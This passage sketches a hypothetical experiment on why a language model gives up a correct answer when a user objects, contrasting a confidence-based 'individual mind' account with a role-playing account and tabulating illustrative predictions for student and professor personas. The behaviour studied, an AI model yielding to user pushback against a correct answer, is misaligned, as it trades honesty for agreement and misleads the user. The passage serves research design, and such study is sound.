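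Suppose researchers want to know why a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. If the model is like an individual mind, it should change its answer when it is unsure, but if it is playing a character, it should do so when that character would. To compare these views, the researchers measure the model's confidence by the probability of its first answer and have it play either a hesitant student or a stubborn professor. The table shows how often each view might predict that the model will change its answer.

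| Situation | Individual mind | Player of characters |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, playing the student | 60% | 60% |
| Unsure, playing the professor | 60% | 10% |
| Sure, playing the student | 10% | 60% |
| Sure, playing the professor | 10% | 10% |

Only the two middle rows can distinguish the construals. Researchers who tested only unsure students and confident professors would confirm both sets of predictions, so each side could report a success. If the model changed its answer about 35 per cent of the time in both middle rows, confidence and character would each explain part of the behaviour. The researchers should then report how much each contributes and look for a way to combine the two explanations, as Sandra Mitchell would advise.
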